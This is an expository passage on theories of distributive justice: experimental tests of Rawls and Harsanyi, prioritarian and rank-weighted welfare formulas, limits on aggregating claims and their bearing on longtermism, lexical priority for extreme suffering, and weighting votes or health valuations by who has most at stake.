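Experimenters have tested Rawls's and Harsanyi's predictions about what people would choose. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer 1992) reports 98 experiments with groups of five students in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw. The students studied four principles: maximising the lowest income, maximising the average income, maximising the average after guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and maximising the average while limiting the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

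In the basic design, each group discussed the principles, usually for about 25 minutes, and tried to agree unanimously on one by secret ballot. The experimenters then chose an income distribution that fit the group's principle and randomly assigned its incomes to the members. A group that failed to agree got a distribution that followed no principle. Some versions had lower minimum incomes and higher top ones, some gave participants a $40 credit and let them lose part of it, and one avoided mentioning justice.

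Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, one chose to maximise the lowest income and ten chose to maximise the average. Most of the rest chose to maximise the average with a guaranteed minimum income. Only seven of the 83 groups that needed unanimity failed to reach it, all of them in Warsaw, where the experimenters had asked for a vote after five minutes. Later experiments also found little support for Rawls's prediction. Only 13.7% of subjects in Schildberg-Hörisch (2010) and 9% in Traub and colleagues (2005) behaved as the difference principle requires.

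These results count more heavily against maximin than against Harsanyi. The students chose between incomes, and since extra money usually helps the poor more, a person who maximises her expected utility may accept a lower average income to secure a decent minimum. The experiments also show what people choose when they might end up among the worst-off themselves, which is different from what they think the worst-off are owed.

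A guaranteed minimum is a separate rule. In the health department's table, a minimum of 40 rules out X, and Z has the largest total of the remaining options. A minimum of 50 leaves only Y. Rawls later counted a principle of this kind among the reasonable liberal conceptions of justice, though he still preferred his own.

### Prioritarianism

Prioritarianism gives extra weight to the welfare of the worst-off without always putting their interests first. Derek Parfit, who set out the view in 1991, compared utility with money. Just as an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one, an extra unit of utility matters less morally when it goes to someone who already has a lot of it.

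Adler (2009), in *Future Generations*, states the view as a formula. Outcomes are ranked by

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ),

where g always rises as utility rises, but ever more slowly. The square root is one such function. Raising someone from 1 to 4 adds 1 to the sum of square roots, and raising someone from 100 to 103 adds about 0.15.

Adler bases the formula on people's competing claims, an idea he takes from Thomas Nagel. Anyone who would be better off under one option has a claim in its favour, which is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she is. Adler measures utility over whole lives, so someone who falls ill after eighty good years may have a weaker claim than a healthy young person with a bleak life ahead.

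Prioritarianism differs from egalitarianism, which holds that inequality is bad in itself. If the department cut Groups 1 and 2 from 101 to 1 under X, all three groups would be equal. An egalitarian would consider this an improvement in one respect, but a prioritarian would not, because the cut only makes people worse off.

### From the sum to maximin

The formula leaves open how steeply g should flatten. Adler favours a family of functions, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, in which a single number α sets the aversion to inequality:

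g(u) = u^(1−α) / (1−α).

At α = 0 this is the utilitarian sum. At α = 1 the fraction is undefined, but the limiting case adds the logarithms of the utilities, which ranks options in the same order as multiplying them. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches leximin. The example then gives these scores, with the product in the row for α = 1:

| α | X | Y | Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
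| 0 | 203 | 153 | 160 | X |
| 0.5 | 42.2 | 42.8 | 43.6 | Z |
| 1 | 10,201 | 132,651 | 144,000 | Z |
| 2 | −1.0198 | −0.0588 | −0.0583 | Z |
| 3 | −0.50010 | −0.00058 | −0.00059 | Y |

At α = 2, for instance, g(u) is −1/u. Z scores −(1/60 + 1/60 + 1/40), or −0.0583, and Y scores −(3/51), or −0.0588, so Z wins narrowly. X wins when α is below about 0.43, Z wins between about 0.43 and 2.42, and Y wins above that.

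The same family can avoid Harsanyi's objection to maximin in the antibiotic example, but only if α is low enough. Suppose the healthy patient's life has a utility of 10 if he dies now and 60 if he recovers, and the cancer patient's has 5 without the drug and 6 with it. Under maximin, the cancer patient gets the drug, because that raises the lowest utility from 5 to 6. At α = 0, 1 or 2, the healthy patient gets it, but at α = 3 the cancer patient does.

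### Absolute level or rank

Parfit and Adler hold that the importance of a gain depends on how well off the recipient is in absolute terms, regardless of how others fare. In *Relative Priority*, Buchak instead proposes weighting people by their position relative to others. Her rule ranks people from worst-off to best-off, multiplies each person's utility by a weight for their rank, and adds the results. She compares this to the strength of a chain, which depends more on its weakest link than on the others.

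In her example, Ann, Bob and Cecil have utilities of either 200, 100 and 300, or 200 each. The total is 600 both ways. With weights of 5 for the worst-off, 3 for the middle person and 1 for the best-off, the unequal distribution scores 1,400 and the equal one 1,800. An ordinary prioritarian also prefers the equal distribution, but because extra utility matters less the better off a person already is, whatever their rank. If utilities of 100, 200 and 300 have moral values of 100, 190 and 250, the unequal distribution scores 540 and the equal one 570.

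Prioritarianism selects Z over a wide range of α, but no set of rank weights does. With Buchak's weights, X scores 409, Y 459 and Z 440. More generally, a rank-weighted rule selects X if the worst-off group gets less than half of the total weight, and Y if it gets more. Prioritarians value the first units gained by the worst-off group most, but a rank-weighted rule counts each unit the same, whether it lifts the group from 1 to 2 or from 50 to 51, so it doesn't favour stopping at 40.

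Under Buchak's theory of risk, her weights are also those that Harsanyi's impartial observer would use if the observer had an equal chance of being each of the three people and the cautious attitude *r*(*p*) = *p*² from the previous section. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman objects that Buchak's defence of rank weights relies on this assumption of equal chances, which he considers untenable. The argument from the weakest link does not assume equal chances.

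A drawback of using ranks is that people unaffected by a choice can change which option comes out ahead. Suppose Ann and Bob will have either 125 and 200, or 100 and 300. If Cecil has 150 in any case, the first option scores higher under Buchak's weights, by 1,275 to 1,250. If he has 0, the second scores higher, by 600 to 575, because Ann is no longer the worst-off. This happens even if Ann and Bob have never heard of Cecil. Buchak accepts the result, saying that what is best for Ann and Bob may differ from what is best for all three, and that a planner has to decide whose good she is promoting. Her answer is coherent, but it makes the better option depend on whom the planner counts. Adler's formula avoids this because Cecil adds the same amount to both options' totals.

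### Overriding what people want under risk

In the earlier coin example, a prioritarian planner who adds square roots after the toss refuses a gamble that both people want. Buchak shows that such a conflict arises even when only one person exists. Suppose Ann, alone in the world, can have 200 for certain or a fair coin toss between 100 and 300. She maximises expected utility, so she is indifferent, and adding a tiny bonus to the toss would make her prefer it. With the moral values above, a prioritarian planner scores the toss at 175 and the certain option at 190, so he would refuse the toss on her behalf even with the bonus, although he cares only about her welfare.

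Prioritarians can reply by applying g to each person's expected utility before the coin lands. The planner then ranks Ann's options as she does, and also accepts the toss in the two-person case. But he violates independence, as did the planner who multiplied expected utilities. Adler instead scores final outcomes and then takes the expected score, though he acknowledges that this method is controversial.

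The appeal to claims supports Adler more in the two-person toss than in the case where Ann is alone. In the toss, the planner can take the loser's claim into account without knowing who will lose. When Ann is alone, nobody has a competing claim, so fairness between people gives no reason to overrule her.

Buchak's rule draws this distinction only in some cases, so its rank weights reduce the problem but don't remove it. If Ann is the only person, she gets all the weight, and the planner defers to her. But suppose Bob also exists and has 200 whatever happens to Ann. If the worse off of the two gets three quarters of the weight, Ann's toss scores 125 or 225, which averages 175, and her certain option scores 200. The planner overrules her again, although Bob has nothing at stake. If Bob had 1,000, the planner would defer to Ann, because she would be the worse off however the coin landed.

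### Choosing the size of the weight

Once we accept equal weights, Harsanyi's argument gives a definite formula for the utilitarian sum. Prioritarians have no comparable argument for setting α at 0.5 rather than 3, and critics complain that any choice is arbitrary. The weights can also become extreme. If α is 1, a small gain to someone at welfare level 1 counts 101 times as much as the same gain to someone at level 101. If α is 2, it counts 10,201 times as much.

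Adler proposes testing possible values of α against judgements about particular cases and adjusting both until they fit, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Someone who is sure that the healthy patient should get the antibiotic, for instance, has a reason to reject an α of 3. The exact value often matters little. For example, Z is the right choice for every α between about 0.43 and 2.42. People will still disagree about the cases, but a utilitarian, who sets α at 0, also has to defend what maximising the sum of welfare implies in them.

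A harder problem is that α has no meaning until the welfare scale has a fixed zero. If we add 100 to every utility in the health department's table, the sum and maximin give the same choices as before. But at α = 1, the product is now about 4.08 million for X, 3.58 million for Z and 3.44 million for Y, so the choice switches from Z to X. Adler places the zero where a life is no better for the person than never existing, and assumes for simplicity that fully informed people would agree on where that is. He notes that his family of functions does not work for negative utilities, so it cannot be applied to lives below that point.

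Buchak raises a related doubt, which goes back to John Broome and David McCarthy. Suppose we would rather have two people moderately happy than one very happy and one unhappy. The reason might be that a unit of welfare matters less the better off someone is. It might also be that going from moderate to great happiness adds less welfare than going from unhappiness to moderate happiness, in which case adding up welfare, as utilitarians do, favors the same distribution. We cannot tell which explanation is right from our preferences between distributions. A prioritarian needs some independent way to measure welfare, whereas rank weights require only comparisons of welfare levels and differences, without a zero point.

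### Future generations

Priority for the worse off has large effects when people live at different times. Adler gives future people's utilities the same weight as everyone else's. If one of two people will have a lifetime utility of 50 and the other 100, a planner who discounts utility by date of birth prefers the earlier person to get the 100, and Adler sees nothing fair in that preference. In another of his examples, Jim's parents freeze him as a fertilised egg, and he is born sixty years later into a life exactly as good as the one he would otherwise have had. Nobody is better or worse off, but a planner who discounts will rank the two outcomes differently.

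Economists also justify discounting on the grounds that later generations will probably be richer, money can earn interest, and distant effects are uncertain. Adler accepts all three points but accounts for them elsewhere in the calculation. He includes wealth when working out how much utility a person gets from further consumption, treats investing the money as one more option to compare, and puts uncertainty in the probabilities.

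Without discounting, however, the utilitarian sum can demand enormous sacrifices. Adler considers two generations of equal size, where utility is proportional to consumption and the first generation can invest resources for the second. As long as interest is positive, the sum tells the first generation to invest everything and consume nothing. Suppose the first generation has 120 units and whatever it saves will double. The best plans are then as follows:

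| α | First generation consumes | Second generation consumes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 240 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 160 |
| 1 | 60 | 120 |
| 2 | 70 | 99 |
| Leximin | 80 | 80 |

Any α above 0 leaves the first generation with something, because each unit it gives up makes it worse off and strengthens its claim to the next one. Adler recommends using such cases to help choose α, instead of giving people less weight because they are born later.

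Leximin requires saving here only because the second generation would otherwise have nothing. Harsanyi considered the more usual case in which technical progress makes later generations richer anyway. The difference principle would then forbid any net saving, since saving would take from a poorer generation to give to a richer one. Rawls avoided this by assuming that people behind the veil of ignorance care about their descendants, which Harsanyi dismissed as ad hoc. A prioritarian with a moderate α can favour some saving for richer descendants if the return is high enough.

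All of this assumes that the same people will exist whatever we do. For choices that affect who exists, Adler tentatively suggests adding g(u) over whoever exists in each outcome, which is meant to treat a person who never exists as having a utility of zero. But at α = 2, for example, each existing person contributes −1/u, which is negative, so adding someone with an excellent life would always make the outcome worse. To use the formula for such choices, a prioritarian needs an α below 1 or a different g.

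## Harms that no number of small benefits can outweigh

Prioritarians give more weight to people who are worse off, but they still add up benefits across people. A case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) makes many people doubt whether benefits should be added up this way. Equipment in the transmitter room of a television station has fallen on a man called Jones and is giving him painful electric shocks. His colleagues can free him now only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If they wait for the match to end, he will be in pain for another hour. Scanlon held that they should rescue him at once, however many people are watching.

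Suppose Jones's utility will be 50 if they free him now and 1 if they wait, and the interruption lowers each viewer's utility from 50 to 49.99. A utilitarian would wait if there were more than 4,900 viewers. A prioritarian would wait only if there were at least about 20,000 viewers with α set at 1, or about six million with α set at 3. Under leximin, they should free Jones now however large the audience is, but the same would be true if he had only 0.01 at stake. Scanlon's verdict seems to depend on how much Jones stands to lose compared with any one viewer.

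### Comparing claims one by one

Scanlon thought that we must be able to justify our conduct to each person separately. Jones can object strongly to being left in pain. Each viewer has a much weaker complaint about missing part of a match, and nobody suffers all the viewers' disappointments together. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, gives two reasons not to add up such complaints. Adding them up treats separate people as if they were one large person who bears every loss. It also seems disrespectful to someone with a grave complaint to weigh trivial ones against it.

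However, a rule that only compares individuals goes too far. If a hospital can save either one person from death or ten people from quadriplegia, the person who would die has the strongest individual claim, yet many people think the hospital should help the ten. In 2014 Alex Voorhoeve proposed a compromise in which we set aside any claims that are too weak compared with the strongest competing claim, then add up the rest.

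Voorhoeve bases the cut-off on what people may refuse to do for each other. Most of us think that a person may refuse to give up the use of her limbs to save a stranger's life, but must put up with a headache to save it. If she could not decently put her headache ahead of the stranger's life, she cannot decently ask a third party to do so. Her claim therefore doesn't count against saving the stranger, and neither do the claims of a billion other people with headaches.

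Suppose a hospital can carry out only one of three treatments, and a claim counts only if it is at least a quarter as strong as the strongest competing claim:

| Treatment | People helped | Strength of each claim | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a death | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Prevent the loss of a leg | 3 | 40 | 120 |
| Set a badly broken arm | 10 | 15 | 150 |

If the hospital must choose between preventing the death and saving the three legs, the leg claims are strong enough to count, and it should save the legs. Between the death and the arms, the arm claims are too weak to count, so it should prevent the death. But between the legs and the arms, the arm claims do count, because 15 is more than a quarter of 40, and the hospital should save the ten arms, whose claims total 150 against 120 for the legs. These pairwise verdicts form a cycle, like Condorcet's majorities.

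The hospital can avoid the circle by comparing every claim with the strongest one among the available options. With all three treatments available, the arm claims don't count, and the hospital should save the legs. If the drug that would prevent the death runs out, the arm claims count again, and the hospital should set the arms. Losing that option changes what the hospital should do for the other thirteen patients, even though it was not going to prevent the death in either case. A defender could say that people with broken arms should not press their claims while someone is dying. That explains why they should give way to the dying patient, but not why they should give way to people with injured legs when the hospital is letting that patient die.

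*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* raises a related difficulty with an example in which a show starts a few minutes late for a googol of people (1 followed by a hundred zeros). It would be strange if the importance of the delay depended on whether preventing it would have required sacrificing a stagehand. If the delay matters enormously, our intuitions about large numbers are badly wrong, and we should distrust the intuition that we must save the stagehand. If it matters very little, losses to different people apparently never add up to a greater loss, and it is a mistake to add any of them, as Voorhoeve's compromise does.

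Voorhoeve's supporters can accept that the delay is enormously bad in total. Their rule concerns what we should do, and it may be wrong to bring about the best outcome if a stagehand must suffer for it. They also argue from what people may refuse to do for each other, so they don't rely only on a reaction to a number that nobody can picture.

### Claims from the far future

*Longtermism* is the view that we can do the most good by improving the far future, because so many people may live then. What we do now usually gives each of them only a tiny chance of a better life, so the case for helping them depends on adding up a vast number of tiny chances. Curran argues that people who accept limits on adding up benefits across people should reject this case, even if future people have the same moral standing as we do.

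In her main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for a treatment that is almost certain to save ten patients who will otherwise die, or fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all, and funding the research would halve that risk. In expectation, the research saves 50 lives and the treatment saves ten.

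Ex ante, each patient stands to gain a near-certain rescue and each citizen a one-in-two-million chance of avoiding death, so a comparison of individuals clearly favours the patients. Voorhoeve's rule favours the citizens only if their claims are strong enough to count, and Curran argues that they are not. She imagines Harry, who sees a child choking across a road. If he crosses, there is a tiny chance that a car will kill him. Most people would say that he must cross anyway. If a tiny risk to his own life does not excuse Harry from helping the child, the citizens' claims are too weak to count against the patients'.

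The ex post view looks more promising for longtermists. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk*, explains the difference with an example about five doses of a medicine. Together the doses could cure Bernard, who is otherwise almost certain to die, or they could vaccinate five other people, exactly one of whom will otherwise develop the fatal disease. Ex ante, Bernard's claim is about five times as strong as any of theirs. Ex post, someone dies either way, so Bernard's claim is only as strong as that of the person who would develop the disease, even though nobody yet knows who that is.

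If each of the 100 million citizens faced a separate risk, Arthur could be almost sure that the research would save roughly 50 people, and he could tell the patients so. But the catastrophe will kill everyone or no one. There is a 99.99995% chance that his donation will make no difference, so Curran discounts each citizen's claim by that amount, which again leaves it too weak to count. She thinks most attempts to help the far future are similar, because we cannot predictably control what happens then. The size of the danger doesn't matter if we can reduce it only slightly. She allows for exceptions, such as leaving money in trust, and accepts that future people might have stronger claims if they will be very badly off.

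A longtermist might change the order of the steps. One death is serious enough to count against another, so Arthur could add up the 100 million claims first and then discount the total, which brings him back to 50 lives. Curran replies with the case of a new flight path that would save many passengers time but expose an island's only inhabitant to a tiny risk of being hit by a falling plane. If we compare claims before discounting them, the passengers' convenience can never count against his death, so we could never allow the flights.

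There is also an argument that even someone who refuses to add up different people's welfare should care about the far future. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, considers a stricter view that goes back to John Taurek, who denied that five deaths are worse than one, because there is nobody for whom they are worse. On Moreno's version, we should look for the individual with the strongest claim, which depends on how much she could gain and how badly off she is. Most people who will ever live are probably still to come, so the person who could gain most and the worst-off person of all time are probably among them.

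Moreno thinks the argument fails once we take probabilities into account. She compares two ways of lowering a thousand people's risk of death by 0.001 each. If they are all on one ship, there is a one in a thousand chance of saving them all, and otherwise nobody benefits. If they have a disease that kills each of them independently, the chance of saving at least one is about 63%. Someone who cares about satisfying at least one strong claim therefore has more reason to help the patients. Preventing extinction resembles the ship case, so Moreno tentatively concludes that people who reject aggregation should focus on the near and medium term, though she still allows work on extinction risks where it has a good enough chance of success.

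The ship example also shows a weakness in this way of discounting. Suppose a coastguard can fit a safety device to 5,000 such ships, whose risks are independent. If it considers one ship at a time, each device will almost certainly save nobody, so discounting implies that the money should go to a single patient with a certain cure every time. If it considers the whole fleet, the chance of saving at least one ship is above 99%, and it can expect to save 5,000 lives. The right choice should not depend on whether the coastguard considers the ships separately or together.

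This does not help longtermism, because humanity can go extinct only once. But protection against floods and earthquakes often involves many small reductions in shared risks, and Curran concedes that her argument probably rules out some of this protection. She suspects that no moral theory can both forbid sacrificing one person for the convenience of many and permit work on catastrophic risks.

### Priority for extreme suffering

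Scanlon and Voorhoeve limit which claims we may add up. Other philosophers think that some harms are so bad that no amount of anything else can make up for them. Preventing such harms then has *lexical priority*, a term that refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding argues that our highest priority should be to minimise the moments in which someone suffers so intensely that she judges that nothing could outweigh it. He calls such suffering "black" and other intense suffering "red". He would also treat suffering of comparable intensity as black when the sufferer cannot make such a judgement.

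Vinding's main example is Dax Cowart, who was severely burned over two thirds of his skin in a 1973 gas explosion. Doctors treated him by force for ten months, although he repeatedly asked to die. He later became a lawyer, married and considered his life happy, but he still wished he had been killed rather than treated, and thought no happiness could compensate for what he went through. In effect, Vinding's principle is that we should not tell people like Cowart that they are wrong about this.

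Someone in a state of bliss might judge just as sincerely that her happiness could outweigh any suffering. Vinding thinks we can reasonably doubt that such states exist, and proposes that if the two judgements conflict, we should side with the worst-off. Sufferers' testimony alone therefore cannot establish the principle. We also need a reason to defer to them. Sufferers can also change their minds. Some patients who beg for treatment to stop are later glad that it continued, yet Vinding's principle gives decisive weight to what they thought at the worst moment.

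The principle also implies that a split second of black suffering is worse than red suffering of any duration. Vinding accepts this in theory, but says that in practice anyone who suffers intensely for a long time will almost surely come to find it unbearable, so we should try to prevent both kinds.

### Mogensen's argument

It is possible to reach a similar conclusion without relying on what sufferers say. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives it from general principles about populations. The conclusion is *lexical threshold negative utilitarianism*. It holds that there is a kind of tortured life so bad that adding even one makes the world worse, however many happy lives we add with it and however happy they are. Mogensen does not endorse this view, but he thinks each of the five premises that lead to it is plausible:

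1. Completeness: we can compare any two populations.
2. Transitivity, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but for populations instead of gambles.
3. Separability: adding the same people to two populations never changes which is better.
4. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
5. However many good lives we add to a population, adding enough lives that are not worth living makes the result worse than adding nobody, even if those lives are only slightly bad.

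Suppose that ten billion tortured lives are enough to make premise 4 true. Suppose also, for contradiction, that one tortured life is no worse than a million slightly bad lives. By separability, two tortured lives would then be at least as good as one tortured life and a million slightly bad ones, which would be at least as good as two million slightly bad ones. Repeating this step shows that ten billion tortured lives would be at least as good as ten billion times a million slightly bad ones, which contradicts premise 4. The same argument works for any other number in place of a million, so by completeness, one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

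However many blissful lives we add to the world, premise 5 implies that adding some number of slightly bad lives with them would leave the world worse than it was before any were added. One tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives together, so by separability and transitivity, adding the blissful lives and one tortured life would also make the world worse.

The most disturbing consequence is that if the future will contain even one such life, it would be better if nobody else ever came to exist. Mogensen notes that defenders could set the threshold at suffering so terrible that it may never occur. They could also reply that the view only ranks outcomes, and that we may have other reasons to preserve humanity. He doubts that intuition gives the view much independent support. In Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child, and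 many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks these readers object to using the child as a means. When he imagines a child whose suffering does nothing to produce the city's happiness, but whose rescue would destroy that happiness, he no longer finds it obvious that the rescue would be for the best.

Critics who want to avoid the conclusion have to reject a premise. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have rejected transitivity, which Mogensen says he cannot take seriously. Average utilitarians reject separability, because adding a person can raise the average in a miserable population and lower it in a happy one. The value of having a child could then depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Ruth Chang and Derek Parfit have argued that one population can be neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as another. Rejecting completeness for this reason changes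 little, since the other premises still imply that some number of tortured lives cannot be outweighed, perhaps ten billion, which is small compared with the number of lives the future could contain.

Total utilitarians reject premise 4. They accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion that ten billion lives of agony are better than a sufficiently large number of lives that are almost worth living. A critic might instead say that the two populations cannot be compared. But if she keeps the other premises apart from completeness, she must accept that extinction would not be worse than a future with enough tortured lives, however many blissful lives it also contained.

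Premise 5 has had less attention. A critic can reject it by describing each person's welfare with two numbers, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning, and one for trivial goods and bads. She adds up each number separately across people and compares the trivial totals only if the deep totals are equal. One life at (1, 0) then outweighs any number of lives at (0, −1). This removes the priority of torture over happiness, since enough deeply good lives can outweigh a tortured one, but it does so by giving some goods lexical priority over small bads.

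This choice matters in practice when we weigh the lives of animals against those of humans. American farms produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007, and Mogensen thinks that if these chickens' lives are not worth living, they may be only slightly bad. If premise 5 is true, there could be enough such lives to outweigh all the good in human lives. A critic who rejects premise 5 can say that the best human lives outweigh the chickens' lives, however many chickens there are.

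Lexical views also have difficulty with risk. If even the smallest chance of extreme suffering takes priority over everything else, nobody is allowed to drive to a concert, because a crash might leave someone burning in a car. If only chances above one in a million matter, each driver is allowed to go. But after five million trips with independent risks just below that limit, someone will almost certainly have burned.

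### Small steps from torture to mild pain

In *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, Vinding (2020) describes the sequence argument as perhaps the most common objection to lexical views. Suppose pain comes in a hundred levels, from a sore fingernail at 1 to torture at 100. One person being tortured seems less bad than ten people suffering at level 99 for just as long. That seems less bad than a hundred people suffering at level 98, and so on. After 99 steps, we reach 10⁹⁹ people with sore fingernails. If each step makes things worse and "worse than" is transitive, the sore fingernails are together worse than the torture.

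Anyone who thinks torture is worse than any number of sore fingernails must reject at least one step or give up transitivity. Multiplying the number of people by a million at each step, instead of by ten, would not avoid this. If every outcome is comparable with every other, there must be some group whose pain cannot be outweighed by the pain of any number of people one level down. That seems odd, because the two levels are almost the same.

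One reply to the objection that any threshold is arbitrary is that a small change in the cause of a pain can produce a large change in the person's attitude to it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Clarifying lexical thresholds* discusses a view that puts the threshold at unbearable suffering, defined as suffering so intense that the person cannot consent to it. If we heat a metal plate one degree at a time, there may come a point where the person holding it can no longer agree to go on, which gives a reason to put the threshold there. However, the ability to consent may also fade gradually, and then the same objection applies to any threshold along the way.

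Vinding also argues that a lexical view doesn't need an abrupt break between neighbouring levels of suffering. One way to avoid a break is to count the first person at each level at that level's full value, and each additional person at half the value of the one before. One person being tortured at level 100 then counts for 100, and two people in slightly milder pain at level 99 count for 148.5, so the two outweigh the one. But any number of people at level 50 count for less than 100 in total, so they never outweigh the person being tortured. It takes seven people at level 100 to outweigh any number of people at level 99.

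The break is now less abrupt, but the tenth person to be tortured counts for only about 0.2. A slower decline would look less harsh, but as long as the total has a ceiling, later victims must eventually count for almost nothing. How much a person's torture matters would then depend on how many others are tortured, which violates separability. A supporter of Mogensen's argument cannot use this reply, because the argument depends on separability.

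Another option is to give up completeness and say that some neighbouring groups in the sequence can't be ranked against each other, even as equals. This breaks the chain without a sharp boundary, but many comparisons that seemed easy will have no answer.

Critics of lexical views often attribute the intuition that no number of sore fingernails could be as bad as torture to a failure to grasp large numbers. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* argues that someone who denies that any amount of ugly art could be as bad as unbearable suffering need not be confused about numbers. She may see a difference in kind, and the same could be true of mild discomfort. This shows that the intuition may have another source, but the two cases differ. Discomfort and torture are both kinds of suffering, with many degrees between them, while no such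 series connects ugly art with torture.

Views that always add up harms and benefits may face a similar problem. *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean* argues that views on which enough good lives can always outweigh a smaller number of better ones must accept either that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse lives, or that a great many populations cannot be compared. Pain suggests why. If we always add, enough people in the faintest pain can outweigh one person's torture, but no number of people in no pain can, even though the step from the faintest pain to none is no larger than the steps before it. A utilitarian can reply that the absence of pain is a natural boundary. Defenders of lexical views would say the same of the point where suffering becomes unbearable, but that point is much harder to locate.

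## Whether those who suffer most should have more say

Under Vinding's principle, people in unbearable pain have the final say on whether anything could outweigh it. In a referendum on hospital funding, they would each get one vote, like everyone else. The three main arguments for giving them more say are that they have the most at stake, that they know what suffering is like, and that other people usually outvote them or decide without them.

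### Power in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people should have power over a decision in proportion to how much it affects their interests. By interests they mean how well a person's life goes, so strong feelings about an issue don't earn anyone extra votes. Equal votes are fair in a national election, where everyone has roughly as much at stake. We already accept unequal power in other cases. Towns settle local matters without asking the rest of the country, and no one gets a vote on what other people are allowed to think. Equal votes can even be disrespectful if they let people with little at stake overrule those with a lot to lose.

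Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove a theorem that connects voting with prioritarianism. Suppose people vote on two options at a time, always for the one that is better for them, and the weight of each person's vote is the difference between their g(u) under the two options. The option with the higher prioritarian total then always wins. With the square root as g, the votes in the health department's example are as follows:

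| Vote | Groups 1 and 2 together | Group 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 5.8 for X | 6.1 for Y | Y |
| X against Z | 4.6 for X | 5.3 for Z | Z |
| Y against Z | 1.2 for Z | 0.8 for Y | Z |

Group 3 outweighs the other two groups when X would leave it at 1, but not when it will have at least 40 under either option. Without the square root, X would beat Y by 100 to 50. Condorcet's cycles cannot occur, because the votes always match a single set of totals.

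Even if officials could measure stakes this precisely, they might still need a vote, because they often know how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option those people prefer. For example, it may be obvious that a new road would change the lives of everyone beside it, but only the residents know whether they want it.

The theorem assumes that people vote for their own interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey are not worried about people who vote for the common good instead, since such votes should add to the majority for good options. This is true only if those voters are right about the common good; otherwise, the rule gives extra weight to the mistaken moral views of whoever has the most at stake.

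In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) agree that votes should depend on stakes, but they object to giving priority to the worse off. In their example, one person's life plans depend on a decision, while another has almost nothing at stake but is slightly worse off than justice requires. They think Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have to give the second person more votes. The theorem's formula does not imply this. If the first person would fall from 101 to 51 and the second from 1 to 0.9, the first person's weight is about 2.9 and the second's is about 0.05.

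A more serious objection of theirs is that weights based on one theory of justice settle part of people's disagreement about what justice requires before anyone has voted. Angell and Huseby would consider only how much a decision affects each person's interests, because they think people should be able to shape their own lives. But someone still has to decide which interests count and how much. Angell and Huseby also suggest that autonomy matters more for people who have little of it, which brings back some priority for the worse off.

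Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca propose giving everyone the same total amount of voting power, which each person can divide among the decisions that affect them. Someone in chronic pain could then use most of hers on decisions about pain clinics, and no official would have to measure her stake. But if she is also poor and about to lose her home, she has to spread the same amount over more decisions.

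### Patients and the public

Health services provide a test of the second argument, that sufferers know more. They often compare treatments in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and a year with an illness counts as the illness's utility. One way to measure utility is the *time trade-off*. If someone thinks ten years with an illness are as good as eight healthy years, its utility for her is 0.8.

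Peeters (2011), in *Mind the gap*, combined 30 studies and found that patients on average valued states of health more highly than other people did. In time trade-offs, the average gap was 0.05. It was 0.24 in the three comparisons where patients valued their own health, and 0.02 where both groups valued a written description. There was no significant gap when the values came from choices between gambles. The analysis left out mental illness, and results varied a lot between studies.

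A gap of this kind can change which treatments a health service pays for, though not always to patients' advantage. Using patients' values instead of the public's strengthens the case for keeping disabled people alive but weakens the case for curing them. Suppose the public values a year with a disability at 0.6 of a healthy year, and people who have the disability value it at 0.8. A drug that lets someone with the disability live ten years longer is worth 6 QALYs on the public's values and 8 on the patients'. A cure that gives someone ten healthy years instead of ten years with the disability is worth 4 QALYs on the public's values and 2 on the patients'.

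One cause of the gap is *adaptation*, the tendency to rate life with an illness or disability more highly after living with it for some time. *Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviews 82 articles on whether to ask patients or the public. Those who favour asking patients point out that a paralysed cyclist may take up a wheelchair sport, learn new skills or find new goals, and that healthy people fail to foresee this and think mainly about what they would lose. Those who favour asking the public reply that patients may be in denial, forget what full health is like or resign themselves to expecting less. The review lists patients' growing stoicism as an argument for both sides, and supports each with the same quotation.

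People who have recovered from a condition may not judge it reliably, even though they have lived both with and without it. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 people who had undergone a colostomy, an operation that redirects the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Surgeons had since restored normal bowel function in 100 of them. These former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did, and about as low as 567 members of the public did. The researchers suggest that former patients relied on a theory of how the colostomy must have affected them, instead of remembering what it was like.

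Another possible explanation is that the former patients in the earlier study remembered accurately, because their time with a colostomy really was worse. In *Happily hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) followed colostomy patients for six months and reported that those with a permanent colostomy adapted while those with a temporary one did not.

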